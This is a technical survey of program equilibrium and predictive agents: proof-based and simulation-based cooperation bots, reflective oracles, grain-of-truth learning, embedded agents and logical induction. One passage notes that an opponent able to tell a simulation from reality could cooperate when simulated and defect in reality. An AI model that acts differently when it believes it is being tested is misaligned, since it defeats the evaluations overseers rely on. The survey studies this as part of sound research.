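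Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and their moves are a and b. The first player could switch to a program that sends the same signal but makes a best reply to b. The second program would still play b, because its input hasn't changed. In equilibrium this switch can't benefit the first player, so a must already be a best reply to b. By the same argument b is a best reply to a, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

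The theorem applies to a player who can publish one program and run another, however sophisticated the published program is. It also applies if the players can only test each other's programs on sample inputs and the programs can distinguish the real game from a test. So before working on proofs or simulations, a builder needs a way to show that the published code is the code that will run.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency with the same eight programs and found sharp thresholds for full cooperation. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. If programs cooperate only when they assign at least 80% probability to facing an opponent they would cooperate with, full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.48. If they require only 50%, the threshold is 0.14, or 0.07 for a different kind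 of signal. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs, but it makes sense that more cautious programs need better information.

### Running the opponent instead

Proofs are hard to find for complicated programs, so it is tempting to run the opponent and copy its move:

```
copybot(opponent):
    return opponent(copybot)
```

`copybot` runs the other player's program and copies its move. This works if the other player chooses their program second, since they then do best by submitting one that cooperates. But two copies of `copybot` run each other forever, so neither chooses a move.

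Oesterheld fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) by adding a small probability of cooperating without looking:

```
groundedbot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    otherwise:
        return opponent(groundedbot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε. The chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chance of more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last run in the chain cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs always cooperate. The strategy resembles tit for tat in the repeated game, where a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, except that these programs copy the opponent's move in a simulation.

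An opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε. This is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation only if ε is greater than 1/2.

A mixed strategy can be more profitable. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability x, independently in each run. `groundedbot` then cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x, and the opponent's average payoff is

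3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

Substituting for y gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

An opponent that always cooperates (x = 1) gets 3. The payoff curve bends downwards, so x = 1 is the best choice if the slope there, 1 − 3ε, isn't negative. If ε is above 1/3, some mixed strategy does better. With ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six gets 3.02.

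*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because it sets the payoff for defecting alone at 4 instead of 5. This removes the xy term, so the payoff is linear in x, and constant and mixed defection have the same limit.

A builder would normally choose a much smaller ε. Against a constant defector, `groundedbot` gets 1 − ε on average instead of 1, so a small ε limits the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. The simulated program must be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, as in Newcomb's problem. An opponent that can tell will cooperate in the simulation, defect in reality and get 5 every time.

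### More than two players

With three players, the obvious extension is to cooperate with probability ε and otherwise run both opponents. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the process has only a 1/9 chance of ending. Running just one randomly chosen opponent prevents this growth in the number of runs but loses information. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which one player has to punish whichever of the other two defected first. If that player runs only one opponent and observes a defection, it can't tell whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

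Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.25 and the list begins 0.62, 0.81, 0.40, 0.12, the count is 3. The program then acts as if it were in the fourth round of an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in the third round, it runs every program, including itself, on the list without its first number, which gives a count of 2. It works out the earlier rounds by removing more numbers. A program with a count of 0 makes its opening move without running anything, so the process always ends. Each program can therefore respond to the whole imaginary history rather than to just one move.

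Unless the programs store their results, the number of simulations grows exponentially. With three players and a count of 10, each program makes about a million simulations, only 30 of which are different. Storing the results keeps the expected running time finite, and it then grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

With a shared list, simulation can sustain almost every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. For any payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, there is an equilibrium of these programs if ε is small enough. Simulation can also sustain outcomes that need a joint coin toss, such as the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma taking turns to exploit each other.

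If each program has its own private list instead, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Any pirate can hire a lawyer, but a lawyer stops a defector only if two pirates hire one, and then everyone gets 9.

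Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same across all simulations in a run. Each of the other two programs simulates pirate 1 with its own random numbers, so each observes the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring a lawyer, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 gets more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. With a shared list of random numbers, the two would always respond together.

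Cooper and colleagues also proved that no other simulation-based design can recover the full folk theorem without shared randomness. But private lists are enough if each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 has this property, because cooperating always gives the other player 3 and defecting always gives oneself 1. The pirates' game doesn't have it, because one lawyer alone achieves nothing and two achieve a lot.

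### Programs with adjustable parameters

Neither proof nor simulation directly describes players who adjust their programs by gradient descent, as developers do with neural networks. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study a continuous version in which player 1 chooses a number θ₁ and player 2 chooses θ₂. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behavior responds to the other's number.

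Suppose both numbers start at 0, so that both players cooperate half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player's expected payoff is 1 − x + 4y − xy, which falls at a rate of 3/2 per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating and rises at a rate of 7/2 per unit increase in the other's. Increasing θ₁ raises the second player's probability γ times as fast as the first player's. The first player therefore gains by becoming more cooperative if γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

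This threshold applies only near the starting point. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the numbers can range from −10 to 10. If both players reach 10, they almost always cooperate and get about 3 each. But if one player then jumps to −10, that player cooperates less than 1% of the time while the other still cooperates 99% of the time, so the player who jumped gets about 4.96. Small steps can lead two players towards cooperation that isn't an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues' test for this holds one player at the boundary and checks whether the other's payoff keeps rising as that player's number increases to the boundary.

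The model also assumes part of the answer, because the players don't choose γ. When Todorov and colleagues let them learn the coupling in a neural version, training reached cooperation if it started above the threshold, but didn't reliably reach cooperation if it started with no coupling, even though the model could represent it.

### Which method to use

| | Comparing code | Searching for a proof | Simulating with probability 1 − ε |
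| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates with a rewritten copy | No | Yes, if the search is long enough | Yes |
| What the opponent must be like | Identical | Simple enough to reason about | Possible to run under realistic conditions |
| Average payoff against a constant defector | 1 | 1 | 1 − ε |
| Cost with two players | One comparison | Can grow exponentially with proof length | About 1/ε runs against a copy |
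| Outcomes it can sustain | All in Tennenholtz's folk theorem | Mutual cooperation, but no general folk theorem | Nearly all with shared randomness, fewer without |

Game theorists have no agreed definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that when he and his co-authors presented their work at a conference, one game theorist found it strange that no formal solution concept included robustness. Informally, it usually means that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code looks. Simulation fits this idea best, because it treats two programs the same way if they act alike. A proof search may treat them differently if only one has code that is easy to reason about. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because DupocBot rewards opponents for being easy to understand.

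Simulation is more practical than proof for large neural networks, because running a network is routine but proving how it will behave may be impossible. Filan suggests reading the results about proofs as a model of agents with good but imperfect beliefs about each other, though nothing like Löb's theorem may hold for such beliefs. Critch and colleagues provide some support with a probabilistic version of DupocBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time. They still need exact proofs about probabilities, so this result only partly answers the concern about imperfect beliefs.

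For short programs written for the purpose, searching for a proof has the advantage that a defector can never exploit it. It also works when the programs can't share random numbers or hide from each other whether a run is real or simulated.

The two players don't have to use the same method. Oesterheld proved that DupocBot, CIMCIC and `groundedbot` all cooperate with one another. For example, if DupocBot cooperates with `groundedbot`, then `groundedbot` cooperates too, because it either copies that move or cooperates anyway. So if DupocBot found a proof that `groundedbot` cooperates, `groundedbot` would cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot, with unlimited proof searches, can join them if it accepts opponents that defect against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε instead of always, because `groundedbot` cooperates with a constant defector with probability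 ε. A program that cooperates only with its exact copies defects against all four.

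## Building a predictor that can model agents like itself

The programs in the last section read each other's source code. Most agents can't do this and have to learn about each other by watching. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the other players' strategies and gives each one a prior probability. It updates these probabilities as it observes moves, and it forecasts the next move by averaging over the hypotheses.

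In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such agents in infinitely repeated games where everyone sees every move. They proved that the agents learn to predict each other if each gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth. If the true strategy has prior probability w, the agent's averaged forecast gives every history at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. Not knowing the true strategy then adds at most log₂(1/w) bits to the agent's logarithmic loss over the whole infinite game, so large errors must eventually become rare. The grain can be tiny, since even a w of 1/1000 limits the extra loss to about 10 bits. Because the agents also make the best reply to their forecasts, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

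The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of agents who expect their opponents to play strategies from that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy that never defects first. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class keeps defecting, so the best reply is to defect as well. Before that, an agent only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Its best reply is therefore in the class, whatever its prior over the class.

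This no longer holds if we add tit for tat to the class. Suppose two players have cooperated for four rounds, and one of them now thinks the other is equally likely to be playing tit for tat or to defect from round 5 onwards. Payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Cooperating is worth 19.5 in total, and defecting forever is worth 12. The best plan, worth 19.65, is to defect once and then go back to cooperating if the other player cooperated in that round. No strategy in the class does this, because tit for tat never defects first and the other strategies never return to cooperation.

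*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy to the class may start a process that never ends. If one player's new strategy joins the class, the other player's beliefs change, and so does its best reply. That reply may also be outside the class, and adding it changes the first player's beliefs. To avoid this, the class has to be a fixed point, which means it already contains every best reply to itself.

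### Why larger classes run into trouble

Matching Pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both used deterministic strategies and had learned to predict each other, each could win every round, which is impossible.

John Nachbar turned this kind of conflict into impossibility theorems in 1997 and 2005. For many repeated games, he proved that no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

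- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.
- For every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.

Players could avoid the conflict in Matching Pennies by randomizing, but a Bayesian agent has no reason to randomize unless its actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young added small random amounts, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the payoffs. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players don't randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other.

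Making the class enormous doesn't solve the problem either. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an ideal Bayesian agent, considers every computable environment. It gives each environment the prior weight 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments get more weight. It then searches all possible futures and takes the first action of the best plan. No computer can run AIXI, partly because some of these programs run forever without an output and no program can identify them all. An environment that contains another AIXI is therefore not computable, so AIXI doesn't consider it, and two AIXIs that meet have no grain of truth about each other.

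Giving AIXI a halting oracle does not let it model agents like itself. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that for any deterministic oracle, the ideal predictor of programs that use the oracle needs a stronger one. If those programs also get the stronger oracle, their ideal predictor needs an even stronger one.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this problem with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Roughly, a program can ask the oracle O whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may also consult O, and M may be the program asking the question.

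To define the oracle exactly, let a be the probability that M outputs 1 and b the probability that it outputs 0. Their sum is less than 1 if M might run forever. O is reflective if, for every program M, there is a number q between a and 1 − b such that:

- if p < q, O(M, p) always returns 1;
- if p > q, O(M, p) always returns 0;
- if p = q, O(M, p) may return either, with any probability.

Each call uses fresh randomness. If M always outputs 0 or 1, q is the probability that it outputs 1. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle assigns outputs to the runs that never end.

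A contrarian program can ask the oracle about itself:

```
contrarian():
    if O(contrarian, 1/2) returns 1:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Let r be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to return 1 and r would be 1. If r were above 1/2, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to return 0 and r would be 0. Only r = 1/2 is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold the oracle may toss a coin.

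With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives r = 0.7, and the contrarian outputs 1 with probability 0.3. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because the oracle provides only the contrarian's probabilities. When the threshold is 1/2, anyone who bets on the contrarian's next output will still be wrong half the time.

### Why such an oracle exists

The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues is another fixed-point argument. It uses infinite tables, each listing the probability that the oracle returns 1 on each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. Most such tables are inconsistent, so the proof defines a way to revise them.

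1. If a program's listed probability is above the threshold in a query, set the oracle's probability of returning 1 to 1. If it is below the threshold, set it to 0. If it equals the threshold, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. Run each program for one step and update its entry. A program that stops gets 1 or 0 according to its output. A program that tosses a coin gets the average of the entries for its two possible next states. A program that calls the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by the listed probability of each answer.

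Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that allow a set of revisions for each table. It applies here because the allowed revisions always form a non-empty convex set and vary with the table in the way the theorem requires. So some table is one of its own allowed revisions, and its entries describe a reflective oracle.

The proof doesn't show how to find the table. But if a finite set of programs query the oracle only about each other, and only a limited number of times, Fallenstein and colleagues can construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will then find those answers, although it may take a very long time.

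### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without simulating any agent. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent calls O(E, 1/2) and takes whichever action the oracle returns. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs.

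E has to model the environment, which may contain other agents that query the oracle about programs of their own. E can model these agents like any other program with oracle access. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents' choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. In Matching Pennies, each player must choose heads with probability 1/2, for much the same reason as the contrarian.

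These agents follow causal decision theory, since E computes each payoff by changing the agent's action and holding the other agents' choices fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs divided by 5, E returns "defect" with probability 0.6 + 0.1x if the other player cooperates with probability x. This probability is always above 1/2, so the agents defect, even against an exact copy.

### Learning who the other players are

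In that setup, the agents already have a full model of each other. Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build agents that learn. Their class contains every strategy that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can compute, which includes every computable strategy. It contains its own best replies for three reasons:

- The oracle turns even programs that might never stop into complete strategies, so it is possible to list the whole class.
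- A program with oracle access can compute a suitable average over the class, so the agent's forecasting rule belongs to the class too.
- A program with oracle access can also compute a best reply to that average. It can't always detect an exact tie between two actions, but it can let the oracle choose.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor (2025), completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper had not fully proved this case. In a known, computable, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian agents with beliefs over this class end up playing close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also found that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, a condition included in the 2016 paper.

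The result is compatible with Nachbar's theorems because the class violates the last of his conditions. It contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find which move the t-th program on a list is more likely to make, and makes the other. Every deterministic program in the class appears on the list, so each makes at least one move that this strategy would never make. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real amounts here, and because the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to create exact ties. This is legitimate, but it means rational randomization depends on a very precise property of the oracle.

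If the agents don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing which game it is. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time, though it could win every round by changing its moves. But its prior assigns a very high probability to never being rewarded again if it departs from its routine, so it never tries, and nothing it observes can correct this belief.

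Thompson sampling solves this by making agents explore. From time to time, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. If all the agents do this, the probability that any given agent is playing an ε-best reply approaches 1 in any computable game. However, a best reply is defined only relative to the agent's current situation, so if an experiment permanently destroys the agent's chances of a payoff, doing nothing afterwards still counts as one.

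### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its environment but plans its own actions by search. With two actions and two observations possible at each step, there are about a trillion 20-step futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaced most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, and it learns the second from its past actions. For each available action, it estimates the payoff from taking that action now and then behaving as the second mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

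Self-AIXI optimizes only its current action, but its choices improve over time. Each action it takes is at least as good, by its own estimate, as the average action its self-model predicted. That action then becomes data for the self-model, which learns to predict better behavior. The agent never uses a prediction of its current choice as a reason for making it, so it is consistent with the narrower claim about deliberation and prediction that held up earlier.

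Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is another grain-of-truth assumption, that the agent's policy belongs to the class it uses to model itself. The second is a technical condition on how the agent would behave after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth and colleagues later showed that reflective oracles provide a class that satisfies the first assumption, but they note that nobody has shown the second to hold for any combination of classes. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

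Meulemans and colleagues go further and give the agent a single set of hypotheses about whole universes, each containing both the agent and everything else. This changes how the agent reasons about its actions. Suppose h is the history so far, a an action and e the next observation. An ordinary Bayesian agent forecasts with

P(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over environments ν and w is the current weight of each. The action is an input to every environment, so considering it doesn't change the weights. An embedded agent uses

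P(e | h, a) = Σ w(u | h, a) × u(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over universes u. Since each universe also predicts the agent's action, w(u | h, a) is proportional to w(u | h) × u(a | h). Considering an action therefore raises the weight of universes in which the agent would take it. This makes the reasoning evidential.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two similar agents, an embedded agent might give a weight of 0.4 to the universe where both cooperate, 0.4 to the one where both defect, and 0.1 to each universe where only one cooperates. When it considers cooperating, it keeps only the universes in which it cooperates, so the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8 and cooperating is worth 2.4. When it considers defecting, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.2 and defecting is worth 1.8, so it cooperates. An ordinary Bayesian agent would give the other player the same 50% chance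 of cooperating in both cases, expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and defect. Against an exact twin, the embedded agent has even more reason to cooperate.

Unlike the programs that search for proofs, these agents don't need to read each other's code. They believe they are similar partly because of their prior. If one agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies takes little more than that, while a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length takes about 2,000 bits. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore gives far less weight to any one universe with unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe. That may be too little information to justify cooperating, which still has the higher expected reward only if the two agents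 match more than 5/7 of the time.

In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given how similar the agents really are. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, it only has to be optimal given what the agent believes, including its beliefs about that similarity. Spohn's "dependency equilibria" helped inspire both concepts, although he rejects assigning probabilities to one's own options. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective equilibrium, but they need further conditions to prove that the agents reach the objective kind. The difference matters because an agent that always cooperates never sees what its twin would have done if it had defected, so a false belief about their similarity can last forever.

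Evidential reasoning also has a drawback that isn't apparent in the twin example. In the XOR blackmail problem, paying after the letter arrives is evidence that the disaster hasn't happened, so it seems an embedded agent would pay, even though refusing is the better policy.

These agents don't require a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that another idealized predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, can also forecast universes containing agents that use it.

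### When only part of the world is predictable

A grain of truth requires a hypothesis that covers everything the agent observes, which is hard to achieve when the agent is surrounded by people. Kusum asks whether an ideal predictor can at least learn rules that cover part of the data, such as "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it", even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule.

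Solomonoff induction, the ordinary ideal predictor, can fail even at this. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence that always obeys the rule but whose odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts. The predictor gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1 infinitely many times.

Kusum proves that a version of Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle learns every computable rule of this kind. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Ordinary Solomonoff induction doesn't include this hypothesis in its class, because those forecasts aren't computable. The reflective oracle allows the class to include it, so the predictor can't perform much worse than the hypothesis does.

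The theorem also covers rules that only restrict a probability to a range, such as "the chance of a 1 is now between 0.6 and 0.8". Let d be the distance from a forecast to the permitted range. The expected sum of d² over all time is at most (K + C) × ln 2 / 2, where K is the length of the rule's description in bits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the predictor runs.

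Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated in the long run on every sequence, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after reading the forecast. The proof requires that forecasts in the range being tested keep occurring and that the test gives gradually less weight to forecasts near the edge of the range. Like the forecasting algorithm K29, the predictor can pass the test by keeping its forecasts close to 0.5, which makes them of little use.

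The results on partial rules are more useful to a builder. They suggest that an agent could learn the predictable habits of people or programs it can't model completely. But they are about forecasting, and Kusum doesn't show how to turn the forecasts into good choices.

### Whose oracle, and which equilibrium?

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one is limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses at each of the oracle's answers that converges to the right one. The program builds tables of answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^−k. It checks each table for contradictions by running the queried programs for k steps, extends the table if it passes, and backtracks if no extension works. Each part of the table eventually settles, but the user can't know when. Even for the first ten queries, there are about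 10^30 possible tables.

The assumption that everyone uses the same oracle seems to me a bigger problem for a builder than the computing time. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each chooses the north or south side. Each gets 1 if they choose different sides and 0 if they collide. There are three Nash equilibria: the first robot goes north and the second south, the reverse, or both toss a coin and collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. All three oracles give correct forecasts, so a builder can't use accuracy to single out the two that avoid collisions. If the robots come from different companies and use different oracles, each may expect the other to go south, in which case both go north and collide every time.

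Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify. They speculate that it might reasonably model members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. In both cases, something outside the agents' reasoning has already coordinated their expectations.

The problem of choosing an equilibrium is central to the case against relying on prediction in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls an AI system solipsistic if its developers train it as though the world won't react to it. In the opening example, competing booking systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom reservations, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every system does its job well, but restaurants listed as "fully booked" have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

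Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a better predictor might fail to anticipate these reactions. Deploying a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent in the data. People and programs react to forecasts about them. And the number of possible combinations of behavior grows too fast for anyone to model them all.

The point about reactions is weaker than it looks, because self-consistent forecasts often exist and agents that share a reflective oracle can predict each other's probabilities correctly. The other two points are serious practical obstacles, which the theorems avoid only by assuming that agents have unlimited time and a class that contains every computable strategy.

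Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough. Several stable outcomes are usually possible, and some are much better than others. They call the process by which a society selects among these outcomes "cooperation", and they think the people affected need a real say in it. Correctly forecasting that people will put up with a decision does not give them a chance to contest it. This is a claim about legitimacy, so no theorem about forecasting could refute it. The corridor example supports their point about selection, because three perfect predictors can lead to three different outcomes.

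They consider the objection that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. They reply that such a system would still interact with people, institutions and other programs once deployed, and that ignoring them during design only postpones the problem. They recommend testing AI systems against opponents that adapt to the system under test. Those opponents model a system that may be modeling them, and this could go on indefinitely, so the tester has to limit the number of levels of mutual prediction.

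## Predicting with limited computing time

The ideal agents in the last section need a reflective oracle, which no computer can run. A real program has to predict other programs in limited time, and ordinary probability theory doesn't describe a predictor that hasn't finished calculating.

Suppose an agent has the full source code of a deterministic opponent, and let C be the sentence "the opponent cooperates". If C is true, it is provable in arithmetic, so it follows from any other theorem, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so C must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If C is false, the same argument makes its negation certain. The agent must therefore give C a probability of exactly 1 or 0, so it must already know the answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues make this argument about the 87,653rd digit of π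 in *Logical Induction* (2016), and trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

One fix is to require an agent to respect an implication only after proving it. But then nothing determines what probability the agent should give C before it has a proof.

The problem also affects the usual argument for the laws of probability. Someone whose beliefs break these laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that a bettor doesn't can also get the bettor to accept such bets. Only a bettor who knows all of mathematics would be safe. They solve this by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

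### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction treats a program's beliefs as prices in an imaginary market. Each sentence of arithmetic has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of $0.70 corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The definition has three parts:

- A **deductive process** publishes more theorems every day. On day n, it might list everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
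- A **market** sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day.
- A **trader** is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. It must work out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that is polynomial in n.

A trader's net worth on day n has a possible value for each way of labeling sentences true or false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

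For example, suppose the market's price for "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, the trader gains $0.50 a day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

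Many other properties follow from the criterion, because a trader could profit from any pattern that a fast program can detect. Suppose a programmer can quickly write out a list of programs that all eventually stop. By day n, the inductor's price for "the nth program stops" is close to 1, even if that program runs for far longer than the inductor does. If no fast program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

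*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies this to programs that predict each other. A program like DupocBot either finds a proof that its opponent cooperates or doesn't, and a nearly finished search gives it no information. An inductor can instead assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it as more theorems are proved.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. Each day, the algorithm combines traders into one trader, called the trading firm, and then finds prices at which the firm can't make a worthwhile profit.

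1. List all polynomial-time traders. On day n, use the first n of them.
2. For each trader and each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, make a version that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than its budget.
3. Add all these versions together, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The firm's total losses can then never exceed $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's profits.
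4. Search for prices at which the firm's trades on day n can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The gains in step 4 add up to at most $1 over all time, so the firm never exploits the market, and therefore no trader does.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that step 4 succeeds. Consider the rule that adds to each price in a list the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit. For example, if the firm would buy 3 − 5x shares of a sentence at price x, the price is 0.6, where it buys none. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by trying lists of rational numbers one after another.

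The rule is continuous only because each trader's purchases must change continuously with the price. A trader can cut its purchases arbitrarily steeply as a price nears 0.5, but it can't buy one share at every price below 0.5 and none at 0.5.

### A sentence about its own price

This restriction matters most for sentences that refer to the market. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 0.8". X can refer to itself through the same quotation trick that quines use. If the price is below 0.8, X is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise, X is false and a share is worth nothing. Every price is therefore badly wrong, just as every forecast of a contrarian program is wrong.

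There is a new version of X each day, and its price approaches 0.8. Suppose instead that the price were below 0.75 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on each of those days, and at prices above 0.75 buy less, shrinking to nothing at 0.78. Each version of X it buys is true because the price is below 0.8, so a share pays $1 once the deductive process has checked that day's price. The trader gains at least $0.22 per share. If it waits for each purchase to pay before making the next, it never risks more than $0.78 and its profits grow without limit, which the criterion rules out.

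If the price were above 0.85 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares for at least $0.82 each, and those shares would turn out to be worthless. The same reasoning works for any gap, however small, and any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. So the price of "the price of this sentence today is below p" tends to p.

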